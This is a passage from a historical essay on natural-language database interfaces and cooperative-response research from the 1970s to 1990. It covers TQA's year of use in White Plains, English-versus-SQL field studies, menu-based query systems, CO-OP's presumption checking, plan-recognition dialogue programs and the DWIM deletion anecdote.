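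But the grammar worked for only one subject, so somebody had to write a new one whenever LADDER moved to a new application. Androutsopoulos and colleagues report that researchers gradually gave up the approach for this reason.

CHAT-80, by David Warren and Fernando Pereira, translated English into logic and stored its facts, which were about world geography, in the same logical language. That language was Prolog, in which a logical statement is also a program. Other groups reused the code widely. MASQUE, one of the systems they derived from it, translated "What is the capital of each country bordering Greece?" into

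```
answer([Capital, Country]) :-
    is_country(Country),
    borders(Country, greece),
    capital_of(Capital, Country).
```

The query matches every pair of places in which the second is a country that borders Greece and the first is its capital. Prolog finds these pairs by trying candidates and backtracking when one fails, much as Micro-Planner did for SHRDLU. Because the query refers to countries and borders rather than tables and columns, a separate module can translate it for each customer's database. By 1995 most interfaces used an intermediate logical form of this kind.

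### Facts that nobody recorded

Prolog treats any statement it cannot derive from the stored facts as false, a rule known as the closed-world assumption. Without this rule, a program could hardly ever answer "no". Nobody stores a list of the departments that employ no programmers, so a program can answer "Which department has no programmers?" only by assuming that a department with no programmers on record employs none.

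The assumption that anything missing from a database is false is safe for an airline timetable, since a flight that is not listed does not exist. It is less safe for other records. A small sample table from Androutsopoulos and colleagues has a row recording that France borders Spain, but no visible row recording the reverse. If those rows were the whole table, a program that made this assumption would answer "no" to "Does Spain border France?" A geologist who asked such a program which rocks contain no olivine would get the right ones, plus every rock that nobody had yet tested for olivine.

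In the last case, the program parses the question correctly and runs the right query, but the geologist gets a misleading list because the records are incomplete. The database needs a way to record "not tested", and neither a larger grammar nor a model of the geologist would help.

### A year in the White Plains planning department

LUNAR had an early test in 1971, when geologists at a lunar science conference typed in their own questions. By Woods's account, it received 111 requests and answered 78% correctly. Another 12% failed because of small mistakes in the dictionary, and the parser or the rules of interpretation could not handle the remaining 10%. These are good results for people new to a system, but they come from a demonstration that lasted a few days, and nobody's job depended on the answers.

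IBM's Transformational Question Answering system, TQA, had a longer trial. Its developers installed it in the planning department of White Plains, New York, and handed it over to the planners at the start of 1978. *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System* (Damerau, 1981) lists the questions it received that year. The department had five professional staff and a consultant, with some student interns in the summer, and one staff member typed most of the questions. The planners already knew their main file well. It described about 10,000 parcels of land in 40 columns, including owner, address, taxes and a numerical code for land use. Before TQA, any unusual question about the file required a special program from the city's computing centre, which took so long that the planners seldom asked. During the gasoline shortage of 1974, somebody searched the printed file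 by hand for gas stations so that police could direct traffic there.

Damerau traces the question "Where are the gas stations in traffic zone 579?" through the system. The parser found two structures for it, one in which "in traffic zone 579" described the gas stations and one in which it belonged to the sentence as a whole. The next stage of the grammar kept only the first and made explicit that the question involves two locations, the place where each station is and the zone it lies in. A short list of rules written for this database then turned the first location into the column ADDRESS, the second into the column TRAFFIC ZONE, and "gas station" into land use code 553. The logical form specified the address of every parcel with that code in that zone. TQA printed five addresses, each with the parcel's account number. The user had not asked for account numbers, but the designers had decided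 that a bare list of addresses was unsatisfactory, so here too a built-in convention made the answer more useful than a literal one.

The 788 questions asked that year produced the following events. The events overlap because a user could, for instance, replace an unknown word and continue with the same question.

| Event | Times | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| TQA searched the database and replied | 513 | 65.1% |
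| The parser failed to produce a query | 147 | 18.7% |
| A word was not in the dictionary | 119 | 15.1% |
| TQA asked which meaning of a word the user intended | 119 | 15.1% |
| The reply was "nothing in data base" | 61 | 7.7% |
| Processing broke off, usually through a machine failure | 53 | 6.7% |
| An error in TQA's own code stopped the question | 39 | 4.9% |
| The user cancelled | 21 | 2.7% |

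The 65.1% success rate is too high in some ways and too low in others. It counts "nothing in data base" as a success, and without those 61 replies it falls to about 57%. The developers also repaired the system throughout the year, and users who could not get an answer sometimes telephoned one of them for a wording that worked. But when Damerau reran the failed questions on the May 1979 version, with spelling and ambiguous words corrected beforehand, a little over 60% succeeded. He thought many of the rest were too flawed for any system to answer.

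Most of the language failures were gaps in the system's coverage. These included all the unknown words and most of the parsing failures, although some of the sentences that failed to parse were garbled. Inexperience made the vocabulary problem worse. From June to August, when interns were trying out the system, 25% of questions contained unknown words, compared with 11% in the other months. Parsing failures were only slightly more common in the summer, at 20% compared with 18%. Damerau attributes part of the difference to interns asking about things outside the database.

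Ambiguity was common but caused less trouble, at least where TQA detected it. In 119 cases it asked the user to choose, for example between the area of a parcel and the area of a floor. Most of these choices concerned names that a street shared with a neighbourhood or a school. TQA usually resolved ambiguous sentence structure without asking the user, as in the gas station example. The parser found more than one structure for 196 questions, but more than one remained after the next stage for only nine.

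These figures leave out any ambiguity the system missed, and Damerau describes one such case. TQA's dictionary stored "gas station" as a single unit, which the system printed as GAS_STATION. Users began copying what they saw on the screen, and some typed "Gas Station" with capitals. TQA treated capitalised words as names, searched for a landowner called Gas Station, and replied that there was nothing in the database. The user could easily have concluded that White Plains had no gas stations in the zone they had asked about.

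There is almost nothing in the log about answers that were correct but failed to serve the user's purpose. If a planner wanted the total area of some parcels and got a correct list of fifty separate areas, TQA would have recorded the question as completed. The best indirect evidence is that users found the system's regular request for comments a nuisance, mostly because they were satisfied with the answers.

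Some questions take something false for granted, such as the existence of an address, and a correct "nothing" or "no" can then mislead. In *A Note on the Utility of Computing Inferences in a Real Data Base Query Environment*, Damerau (1981) found only six questions in the year's record, less than 1%, for which checking such assumptions would have improved an empty answer. He thought the effort would be better spent on accepting more English. Joshi and Kaplan replied that the planners evidently knew their data thoroughly, and that even a rare misleading answer from a city's land records could lead to a lawsuit. Damerau agreed about the planners, and added that people who know their data tend to check a strange answer by asking another question. The rate would therefore probably be higher among less expert users.

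### English against SQL

People also make mistakes in formal query languages, so a success rate alone does not show whether English was worth having. Jarke, Turner and colleagues (1983), in *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval*, compared English with SQL at New York University's business school, using a database of about 25,000 graduates and other donors and their gifts. The English interface, which they call NLS, had around 800 grammar rules and a special dictionary. It translated questions into SQL and used the same database system as the SQL users.

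The researchers had expected deans and fund-raising officers to use the interface themselves, but these people had neither the time nor the patience for an experiment. Instead, eight paid "advisors" aged 22 to 30, with a little computing experience, took their requests and worked out the answers. One group started with English and the other with SQL, and they switched after about six weeks. The researchers could therefore compare each advisor's work in the two languages, as well as compare the advisors with one another, which mattered because earlier studies had found large differences between individuals.

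Over 87 tasks and 1,081 queries, SQL did better than English on a variety of measures, but English took less effort to use. In an earlier pencil-and-paper experiment, the first that Jarke and colleagues ran in the laboratory, the two languages had come out about equal. Performance was also much poorer than laboratory results had led them to expect, which they attribute to the complexity of real tasks and lenient grading in laboratory work. The average task took more than twelve queries, which gave users many more chances to go wrong than a single question on paper.

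The researchers' example of a simple task shows what "English" meant here. An advisor has to list the Californian alumni whose last names begin with S, and the solution in NLS is

`What are the last names and first names of all California Alumni whose last name is like S% ?`

The closing "like S%" is SQL notation. A person who could write this sentence had already learned part of a query language and where the interface would accept it. The training for NLS largely covered its restrictions and ways around them. Jarke and colleagues acknowledge that such a study measures the effect of one system's restrictions, and that how far the result applies to other systems is an open question.

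Other studies were more favourable to English. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which 55 people, from novices to programmers, used SQL, a graphical interface and a commercial English interface on queries much like those they had practised. No interface was best overall. English seemed better for queries that combined data from many tables and for those that differed from the training queries. A study of Intellect, the best-known commercial product, concluded that English worked well for occasional users with a good knowledge of the database, on question-answering tasks in a restricted field. This fits White Plains, where the planners knew the land records but couldn't program.

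### Staying inside an invisible boundary

The training at New York University addressed a problem that researchers called habitability, which is whether people can express what they need within the language a system accepts. Like SQL, an English interface had strict rules, but users could discover them only by breaking them, whereas a manual lists SQL's rules and any query that obeys them gets an answer.

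Both successes and failures could mislead users about which questions a system could answer. MASQUE could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" Anyone who saw this would assume that it could handle "and", but it could not process the same question without the second "bordering". After a system rejected one question, users avoided others that looked equally hard but that it could have answered.

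Users' worst confusion was between gaps in the grammar and gaps in the data. Suppose a company's database contains nothing about salaries. An employee asks for the average salary in sales, and the interface replies that it cannot understand. She rewords the question several times, since bad wording often causes failures, but no wording will work. Another employee asks about something that is in the database, gets the same reply, and gives up when one more attempt would have succeeded. Androutsopoulos and colleagues report both kinds of behaviour.

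*Robust, cooperative and transportable natural language front ends to databases* (Sparck Jones, 1988) explains why it was hard to give a better error message. When a parser stops at a word, that word may be wrong, an earlier word may have led to a wrong analysis, or the user may have left a word out. If a user asks about a supplier called "Jons", the name may be a misspelling of "Jones", or the user may wrongly believe that such a supplier exists. If a user asks "Does Jones manufacture green parts?" and the database records who supplies parts but not who makes them, the easy reply is that "manufacture" is not in the dictionary. That is true, but it wrongly suggests that the user could get an answer by using another word.

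Sparck Jones also shows what a good reply would need. To "Does Jones supply bronze screws?" the system could answer that it has information about the colours and weights of parts but not about their materials. It can give this answer only if it records that bronze is a material, and that material, colour and weight are properties of the same general kind. An ordinary database does not need these facts, which concern screws and bronze rather than the person asking. The user's false belief about the database causes the trouble, but the program can correct that belief without representing it, by describing the database well.

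A partial remedy was to process questions in separate stages and report the stage at which processing failed. In an interface to land records, "Robinson owning parcels?" fails at the grammar stage. "Does B2 own a hospital?" is grammatical, but B2 is a city block, so the question fails when the program checks what can own what. MASQUE could make this second kind of check with a hierarchy of classes. If a database records salaries only for employees, "What is the salary of each client?" has an answer only for clients who are also employees. If the hierarchy does not let the two classes overlap, the program can report the mismatch instead of printing an empty list.

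The same hierarchy settled many ambiguities. In "List all employees in the company with a driving licence", either the employees or the company might have the licence, and a program can rule out the company if the hierarchy allows only persons to hold driving licences. For "an export licence", it should choose the company. Where the hierarchy could not settle the question, some interfaces asked the user or gave both answers. Parlance answered a request for the average salary of "blacks and hispanics" with two tables, one giving an average for each group and the other a single average for both. TQA later acquired a module that turned the final SQL query back into English, so that users could check it against what they had meant. This exposes a wrong reading even when the program has not detected the ambiguity, provided that the user reads the paraphrase.

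### Sentences from menus

Harry Tennant and his colleagues proposed a more radical solution in 1983. In their system, NLMenu, users could not type questions and instead built them by choosing words and phrases from lists on the screen. To ask about red parts, a user first chose "Find", which activated the lists of attributes, nouns and connecting words. She then chose "color", "and", "name", "of" and "parts", followed by "whose color is" from a list of modifiers. A list of colours appeared, and choosing "red" completed the question.

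NLMenu used a grammar of LADDER's type to show users how they could continue a question. After each choice, it parsed the unfinished sentence and displayed every word or phrase that could come next in a sentence it would accept. Users could therefore build only questions that the system could answer, and they could not misspell anything. The menus also kept users from confusing limits of the grammar with limits of the data, because someone looking for salaries could see that they weren't listed. The grammar was much easier to write because it had to cover only one way of saying each thing. According to its designers, setting up NLMenu for a new application took between 1 and 30 hours of work.

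NLMenu's developers admitted that searching the menus became tedious when questions were long. The system also gave up much of the original attraction of English questions, that people could use words they already knew. The menus made habitability easy by showing users the limits of what the system accepted, but users still had to work out how to fit their questions within those limits.

Shoptalk, a system for running a factory, mixed menus with free English. The user chose a type of action and then filled in a form, typing phrases wherever they were convenient:

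```
put
   object:       the block in the box
   destination:  on the table in the corner
```

Written as a single sentence, this would have the same ambiguity as Winograd's "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". SHRDLU had to check the scene to find out where the description of the object ended. Shoptalk's form already separates the two phrases, so the interpretation does not depend on which objects are present.

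Menus and forms cannot prevent purpose failures, because a user can still build a clear question about red parts when she needs the ones in stock. They did show how far designers can reduce coverage and ambiguity failures just by letting people see what a program accepts.

### When the user changes the data

Few of these interfaces let people change a database in English. If a program misinterprets a question, the user may get a wrong answer, but the data are unchanged and she can ask again. If it misinterprets a request to change the data, anyone who later consults the altered data gets a wrong answer, with no sign of where the error came from.

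ASK, a system from Caltech, accepted new facts in the middle of a conversation, but it could get even a simple change wrong. When a user typed that the home port of the ship Tokyo Maru was Hong Kong, ASK replaced Yokohama with Hong Kong, because its rules allowed a ship only one home port. When he typed "The cargo of the Tokyo Maru is coal", it added coal to the grain already listed, because a ship could carry several cargoes. Both rules are sensible, but if the user meant that the ship had unloaded its grain, the record was now false. ASK printed each change it made, which gave him a chance to object.

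Androutsopoulos and colleagues borrow a harder case from Jim Davidson and Jerrold Kaplan. A company has one table that gives each employee's department and another that gives each department's manager. Brown and Smith both work in sales under Jones, and Baker manages marketing. The user first asks for a list of employees and their managers, and then types "Change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker". The database does not link Brown to a manager directly, so the program can comply either by making Baker the manager of sales or by moving Brown to marketing.

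| Employee | Manager at first | If Baker takes over sales | If Brown moves to marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Fisher | Fisher | Fisher |
| White | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| Brown | Jones | Baker | Baker |
| Smith | Jones | **Baker** | Jones |

In the example, the program takes the first option and prints "Done". It has carried out the literal request, since Brown's manager is now Baker, but it has also given Smith a new manager, which nobody requested. Androutsopoulos and colleagues call the request ambiguous. One could equally call the result a purpose failure, because the request has a single plain meaning and the problem is how the program carried it out. SHRDLU had the same freedom when it cleared a block out of the way, but no one minded where the block went.

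Davidson and Kaplan's system handled such requests with a graph of the user's view of the database, built from what the user had typed and seen. It listed the possible changes and preferred those with the fewest side effects in that view. This user had seen only employees and managers, so moving Brown had no side effects in his view, while replacing Jones had one. The graph is a model of the speaker because it represents what the user believes about the data. The system used it to help choose an action, whereas SHRDLU used its record of what the user had said only to interpret questions.

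A simpler rule might not have done as well. Each option alters exactly one entry in the stored tables, so a program that only minimized changes could not choose between them. For a user who had been reading about departments, moving Brown would be the option with a visible side effect. But the model of the user can also be wrong. Baker may have taken over sales, and the user may have noticed the outdated entry for Brown first. A program with no such model could show the user both outcomes and ask which one he wanted. This seems safer for a change that may be hard to trace later, even if a model is available.

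### Why the market did not grow

In 1985 the consultancy Ovum wrongly forecast that an English interface would be a standard option for database software by 1987. Several products reached the market, and their makers claimed some successes, but in 1995 Androutsopoulos and colleagues wrote that people still regarded such interfaces as research or exotic systems. IBM had stopped selling its product, LanguageAccess, in October 1992, and academic papers on the subject had become much rarer.

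They think there were probably two main reasons: the success of graphical and form-based interfaces, and the problems inherent in English ones. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited, since they had not used most of the systems and no standard tests existed, and they describe any appraisal of the field as impressionistic.

The user studies only weakly support the first reason. In the 1992 experiment, neither English nor a graphical interface was better overall. Questions with "no" or "every", such as "Which company supplies every department?", are easy to ask in English but awkward to express graphically. If buyers had chosen on performance alone, English should have kept at least some of the market.

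English interfaces that performed only as well as their rivals were at a disadvantage because they cost more to install. Database software came with an interpreter for its query language, and building forms was largely automatic. An English interface needed somebody to enter the words and concepts of each new subject and connect them to the tables. Hendrix and Lewis (1981), in *Transportable Natural-Language Interfaces To Databases*, observed that this typically took considerable effort by a specially trained computer professional. Much of the research of the 1980s tried to reduce this work. SRI's TEAM, for instance, got the information by asking the customer's own database administrator questions. For a table of computer chips, it would ask which words mean the same as "processor" and whether one can say "Who are the processors?" One can't, so the program would refer to a processor as "it"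 and not to processors as people. Later researchers tried to reduce the same work by having programs learn from examples.

The second reason covers several problems, of which habitability has the best evidence behind it. It explains the surprising result at New York University, where people using English did worse than people using SQL, although English took less effort. It also explains why an interface could look excellent when used by its maker, who knew its limits, but disappoint a customer. Poor habitability and the cost of installation limited the suitable buyers to a rather small group of organisations whose staff knew the data well, could not write queries, and asked new kinds of question often enough to justify the work of setting up.

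Even a department that fitted this description might stop using the system for reasons unrelated to language. White Plains asked 788 questions in 1978 but only 210 in 1979. Damerau attributes the decline to a new director, who gave planning work to outside consultants, and to building work in the office. His monthly figures support this explanation, since the share of questions that TQA completed did not fall when the number of questions did.

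Nothing in this record suggests that customers rejected the programs because they could not work out why users were asking. The closest complaint is that users assumed a program that accepted English was intelligent and expected common sense from it. In one of the survey's examples, a traveller who asks "Is there a flight to Athens?" may find a bare "yes" unacceptable. Copestake and Spärck Jones (1989) wrote in *Natural language interfaces to databases* that progress depended on general advances in language processing and on more capable databases. By then, other researchers had spent more than a decade on programs that tried to work out what the traveller wanted.

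## Attempts to work out what the user wants, 1970–1990

Jerrold Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) includes the question "Which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners?" Suppose a shopper asks this at a department store's information desk, and no department sells knives. The answer "None" would be correct, but the shopper would still believe that the store sells knives. Kaplan called such replies "stonewalling" because they are correct but narrow and leave the questioner's false belief uncorrected. A helpful person would answer that no department sells knives.

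Kaplan thought that most English interfaces of his day stonewalled, because their designers assumed that a correct answer was always a helpful one. In his example, a program answers a user's four questions correctly. The user asks which students got an F in CIS500 in spring 1977 and gets an empty list. He asks whether anyone failed, and the program answers "no". He asks how many people passed, and it answers "zero". He learns that the university did not give the course that term only when he asks whether it did.

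### What a question reveals about the questioner

Kaplan starts from a convention, in the spirit of Grice's maxims, that someone who asks a question should leave the other person a choice of answers. He defines a presumption of a question as a proposition that follows from every direct answer except one. For example, "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" has two direct answers. "Yes" implies that Sandy took the prelims, but "no" does not, since someone who never took them did not pass them either. So "Sandy took the prelims" is a presumption of the question.

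The same definition lets a hearer infer something about the shopper's beliefs:

1. Any department that the clerk could name in reply would have to sell knives. Only the answer "None" leaves open whether any department does.
2. A shopper who believed that no department sells knives could work out for herself that the answer was "None".
3. People in a cooperative conversation do not ask questions when they already know the answer.
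4. So the shopper does not believe that no department sells knives.

This conclusion is a little weaker than concluding that she believes some department sells knives, since she may not have thought about it. Either way, "No departments sell knives" is the better reply, because it corrects her if she was wrong and also tells her that the answer to her question is "None".

Kaplan's program, CO-OP, gets the same result without going through this argument. It turns each question into a graph of sets and the relations between them. For "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" the graph is

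```
students --- Fs --- courses --- Linguistics
```

Any connected piece of the graph is itself a smaller question. The piece on the right, for instance, is a request for linguistics courses. If that piece matches nothing in the database, the whole question can't match anything either, so anyone who asks the whole question presumes that there are linguistics courses. This graph has nine such pieces apart from the whole: four single sets, three pairs and two chains of three.

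CO-OP first runs the whole query and prints any results. If there are none, it runs the pieces. For example, if the database contains no linguistics courses, then "linguistics courses" and "Fs in linguistics courses" are the two of the nine pieces that return nothing. CO-OP reports the smaller one by printing "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

The program got its graph from the grammar and the dictionary, and its facts from an ordinary database. It needed no separate store of knowledge about universities, so the part that found false presumptions could move to a new database unchanged. Kaplan tried it on a live database that the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado used to keep track of its computer users and their sponsors. In his sample session, an imaginary head of a computer science department looking for research money asks who sponsors active projects in mass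 storage. CO-OP replies that it doesn't know of any projects in mass storage.

The justification for CO-OP concerns what the questioner believes, but the program only checks whether certain sets are empty. It makes the same checks for every user and keeps no record of the result. Later in the session it prints the name of research area 6 for a user who has just read that name in a list. The program follows a built-in convention and has hardly any model of the speaker. The convention will sometimes be wrong about a user. For example, an auditor testing the records may already know that nobody taught CIS500. But the correction is true whatever the user believed, so a wrong guess only adds a few unnecessary words.

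CO-OP had another response for questions that presumed nothing false but still had no matches. When the department head asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods, the answer is nothing, although the database contains both NASA Headquarters and projects in numerical methods. CO-OP reports this and then offers a list of everything NASA Headquarters sponsors in any field. Dropping a condition from the question in this way is harmless when the result is a list on a screen.

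Cheikes (1992), in *Planning Responses From High-Level Goals*, describes several programs that extended the idea. Eric Mays's system compared a question with the structure of the database before running it, so it could flag "Which students teach courses?" if the database had no way to record a student as a teacher. Amihai Motro's system broadened any question that returned no results. If a user asked for the female programmers on a project and there were none, it looked for programmers of either sex. If there were still none, the user had wrongly assumed that the project had programmers. Otherwise, "none" was an adequate answer to the original question. Annie Gal's system used rules that the database already enforced. It could reply that Professor Jones teaches no courses in Middle East Studies because he teaches only Ancient History.

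People who knew their data as well as the White Plains planners seldom needed this kind of help. Cheikes also observes that such systems treated the user purely as someone seeking information and had no access to any further purpose. After the first failure, a colleague who knew that the department head needed money might have mentioned sponsors in a neighbouring field, but CO-OP could not add anything until the user asked another question.

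### The clerk at the railway station

Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen, who began this work at the University of Toronto, tried to work out the user's purpose. In *Beyond question answering* (1982), they claim that users expect a question-answering system to respond to goals they have not stated. They treated an utterance as one more action in a plan. People speak to achieve a goal, just as SHRDLU moved a block to achieve one.

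A planning program describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action can succeed, and its effects. Cohen and Perrault, in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (1979), described requesting and informing in this way. The definitions below slightly simplify the ones that appear in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* by Perrault, Allen and Cohen (1978):

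```
REQUEST(speaker, hearer, action)
  preconditions: speaker believes that hearer can do action
                 speaker believes that hearer believes this too
                 speaker wants to make the request
  effect:        hearer believes that speaker wants action done

INFORM(speaker, hearer, fact)
  preconditions: speaker believes fact
                 speaker wants to inform hearer
  effect:        hearer believes that speaker believes fact
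```

The operators' effects do not include the hearer doing the action or accepting the fact, because a speaker cannot bring either about directly. The program OSCAR used these operators to decide what to say. If OSCAR is outside a closed room and believes that the user is inside, it can plan the request "Please open the door". If it also believes that the user needs a key and doesn't know where it is, it adds that the key is in the closet.

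A hearer can reason backwards from an utterance to the goal it might serve, then look for other obstacles to that goal. Allen wrote a program that did this as an information clerk at a Toronto railway station. Perrault and colleagues explain how it handles a passenger who says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?"

1. The clerk takes the fragment as a request about a train that has something to do with Windsor and 3:15. The time could be an arrival or a departure.
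2. It expects every passenger to want one of two things, to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one.
3. Only departing trains have a destination other than Toronto, so this passenger wants to board the 3:15 to Windsor.
4. To board a train, a passenger must know when and where it leaves. This one has given the time himself, but he probably does not know the gate. The missing gate number is an obstacle to his plan.
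5. The clerk plans an INFORM that removes the obstacle, and answers "Gate 8".

The passenger never mentioned a gate, and his fragment has no verb to show what he was asking. Another passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk can answer "At 6:15 at Gate 7", adding a gate number she did not request. When someone asks "When is the Windsor train?", both expected goals fit, since the train could be going to Windsor or coming from it. The clerk then adopts the goal of finding out which, and asks "The train to Windsor?"

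This clerk does model the speaker, because it represents what the passenger wants and what he already knows. The researchers used the same model to explain indirect requests. *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) includes the rules that someone who wants to know whether a thing is true may want it to be true, and that someone who wants the precondition of an action to hold may want the action. A speaker who asks "Can you pass the salt?" shows that she wants to know whether the hearer can pass it. By the first rule she may want him to be able to, and by the second she may want him to do it. A further rule lowers the rating of any plan whose aim has already been achieved. If she can see that the salt is in front of him, finding out whether he can pass it would achieve nothing, so the request is the more plausible reading.

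Perrault and Allen give an example where a fixed rule would fail. A parent leaving a child at a station asks, "Do you know when the train leaves?" and wants only a yes or a no. The rule that "Do you know" means "Tell me" works for a stranger asking at the information desk, but not for the parent, who already knows the time. A program that had recorded this could avoid the mistake, because a plan to find out the time would give her nothing new.

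### Why plan recognition stayed small

The clerk could assume that a passenger wanted to board a train or meet one because a researcher had put those two goals into the program, along with the plans for achieving them. *Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988) reports that designers usually assumed everyone's knowledge of plans was valid and complete, so that a single library of plans could serve both the user and the system. According to *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering*, this assumption is too strong, and systems that relied on it often failed to infer the questioner's plan.

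*Elements of a Computational Model of Cooperative Response Generation* (Cheikes and Webber, 1989) quotes email that computer users at Berkeley sent to a group of consultants. One user complained that his editor had begun to indent every line automatically and that the only cure he had found was to log out. Because he described the whole problem, a consultant could help him. If he had asked only for a quicker way to log out, a program with a library of correct plans would probably have concluded that he had finished work for the day. A designer would not think to include his actual plan, which was to log out to stop the indentation.

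Libraries also grow quickly once people have more than two reasons for asking. Another Berkeley user asked whether there was a network link to a machine called ucb-euler. He might have wanted to copy a file from it, log in to it or write to somebody there. He added that he wanted to send mail, and the consultant replied with the command to type, without confirming that the link existed. The consultant addressed his goal instead of his literal question, but did not have to infer that goal because the user had stated it.

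Searching for the right goal also took a lot of computation. Perrault and Allen's program built chains of inference forward from the utterance and backward from the expected goals, and tried to connect them. Several rules could apply at every step, and none of them guaranteed a true conclusion. If three rules apply at each step, there are 243 possible chains of five steps. The program rated each partial plan and worked on the best one first, splitting the rating whenever the inferences from one point were incompatible. With only two possible goals, it could discard most chains early. This pruning would be much less effective in an office or a home, where people ask for things for thousands of reasons.

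Perrault and Allen report that the program handled every example in their article. That is about as much evidence as SHRDLU's one published dialogue provides, and much less than the logs from White Plains. Perrault and colleagues also note that the theory so far covered only exchanges of a few sentences in pursuit of a single goal, and left out obligations and feelings. It also could not plan an order like those SHRDLU's users typed. For example, it could not produce "I request you to clear the green block" for a speaker on the telephone who could not see which blocks were on the green one.

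It is hard to tell from the station example how much the model of the passenger contributed. The designer could have written a fixed rule to print the time and gate of whichever train the passenger mentions, leaving out whatever the passenger has just said. This rule gives "Gate 8" to the first passenger and "At 6:15 at Gate 7" to the second. A model of the speaker is more useful when people's goals and knowledge vary more, as with the parent and child. But greater variety also makes the libraries harder to write and the search longer, so the method was easiest to build and run in settings like the station, where a fixed rule could almost replace it.

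By 1992 Cheikes doubted that the work on helpful answers had made much progress. Researchers had written many programs that each imitated one kind of helpful reply, but nobody had shown how to combine them. A respondent often has several helpful things to say, such as the direct answer, a correction and a warning, and has to choose between them. Cheikes and Webber called this the integration problem and had set out to build a system that would make such choices.

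Another option was to have users state their own requirements. Gaasterland, Godfrey and colleagues, in *Cooperative Answers in Database Systems*, describe a system from the early 1990s that stored restrictions for each user. A traveller who hated Kennedy airport could say so once, and when he later asked how to get from Washington to Paris, the system would leave out the route through Kennedy and offer the direct flight from Dulles. The stored restrictions were a model of the speaker, since they represented something he wanted, but the system did not have to guess any of them. A traveller who had ruled out United flights of more than an hour, and later asked for flights that serve breakfast, might not realise why United was missing, so the system mentioned the restriction in its answer and explained how it applied.

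### A guess that deleted files

The clerk and CO-OP only printed answers, so a mistaken guess did limited damage. Warren Teitelman's DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", acted on its guesses. Teitelman wrote it around 1970 for the version of the programming language Lisp he was helping to develop, first at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman and then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. When Lisp came across a name it did not recognise, DWIM looked for a similar one that it did and substituted it. It also had rules for common typing errors. On the terminals of the time, 8 and 9 shared their keys with the two parentheses, so DWIM could read a stray 9 as a closing parenthesis typed without the shift key. Users could choose whether it had to ask before making a correction.

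According to a well-known story, Teitelman added a similar feature to the command interpreter at Xerox. The editor there named backup files by adding a dollar sign to the end of the file name. One day a programmer who wanted to free some disk space typed `delete *$`. The star matches any string of characters, so the command covered every file whose name ended in a dollar sign. There were no backup files, so DWIM reported that it had found no match, ran `delete *` instead, and began to delete everything on the disk. The programmer stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

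The usual source for this story is the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang to which many people have contributed since 1975. The entry names Teitelman and the laboratory but does not give a date, the victim's name or the story's origin. It also repeats the joke that DWIM stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". Such glossaries preserve stories because programmers enjoy telling them, so the incident is best treated as folklore. It is plausible, since DWIM in Lisp could make corrections without asking, but the story concerns a different program, so what is known about the Lisp version cannot confirm it.

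Even as a hypothetical case, the story is a useful comparison with CO-OP. A user who types `delete *$` presumes that some files end in a dollar sign, and here none did. CO-OP would have reported that it found no such files. A purely literal interpreter would also have done no harm, because it would have found nothing to delete. DWIM treated the empty result as a sign of a typing error and dropped one condition from the command. CO-OP did much the same when it listed everything that NASA Headquarters sponsored for the department head, but DWIM's change deleted files.

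DWIM barely modelled its user, so it is a poor example of what happens when a program does. It compared strings of characters and applied rules about typing. The Jargon File claims that Teitelman had fitted those rules to his own mistakes, and that they often mangled the work of people who made different ones. If DWIM had had information that this programmer regularly cleared out his backup files, it might have correctly interpreted his command literally. Asking for confirmation before deleting anything he had not named would have been safe even without information about him. Teitelman's Lisp system also let users undo their commands, which makes a bad guess much less harmful.

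### Water in the refrigerator

Kaplan, the Toronto group and Teitelman all started from the literal content of what a user typed and tried to improve on it. Winograd had come to doubt that this starting point existed. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that even literal meaning depends on a background that speaker and hearer share.

One of their examples is an exchange about a refrigerator. Someone asks whether there is any water in it, and the other person says yes. The first person looks, sees none, and asks where it is. The other replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

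On a Gricean account, the first answer was true but unhelpful, because the hearer understood the words and ignored the reason for the question. Winograd and Flores reject this division between understanding the words and understanding why they were said. In their view, one cannot tell what counts as water in the refrigerator without knowing what the people are doing. A more careful definition only fails in other cases. If "water" means enough liquid to drink, it excludes the eggplant, but it also excludes condensation on the back wall, which a photographer who stores plates in the refrigerator may be asking about. They also do not think that anyone could write out the whole background beforehand, because people notice much of it only when something goes wrong, as when the thirsty person opens the door and finds nothing to drink.

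If they are right, there is no sharp line between an ambiguity failure and a purpose failure. The hearer's mistake can be described as choosing the wrong sense of "water", or as choosing an acceptable sense and missing the point of the question. The example is good evidence that no single definition suits every setting, but much weaker evidence that a program could never work out which definition suits which setting.

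The main defence of literal interpreters is that a restricted domain can fix the background in advance. Suppose a database lists the contents of a kitchen, with entries such as two eggplants and a litre of milk. The program treats "Is there any water in the refrigerator?" as a search for an entry called "water", finds none, and answers "no". It cannot answer "yes, in the cells of the eggplants" because the database doesn't record what cells contain. The designer determined what would count as water by choosing what to record. The land use codes at White Plains determined what counted as a gas station in the same way.

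Winograd and Flores thought that computers were useful in what they called systematic domains, where people have already agreed on regular ways of describing their work, as in bookkeeping. They objected to the idea that a program that performs well in such a domain understands language. Their book also describes The Coordinator, an office messaging program based on Flores's ideas. It had the sender label a message as a request or an offer, for example, so the software did not need to infer the kind of act from the wording.

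A background that the designer fixes in advance works only for users who share it. The photographer who consults the kitchen database also gets the answer "no", and his plates stay damp. The summer interns at White Plains ran into a similar problem. The designer also has to supply a new background for every new subject. In the 1990s, researchers began to automate part of this work with programs that learned from examples.

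## Parsers that learn from examples, 1990–2013

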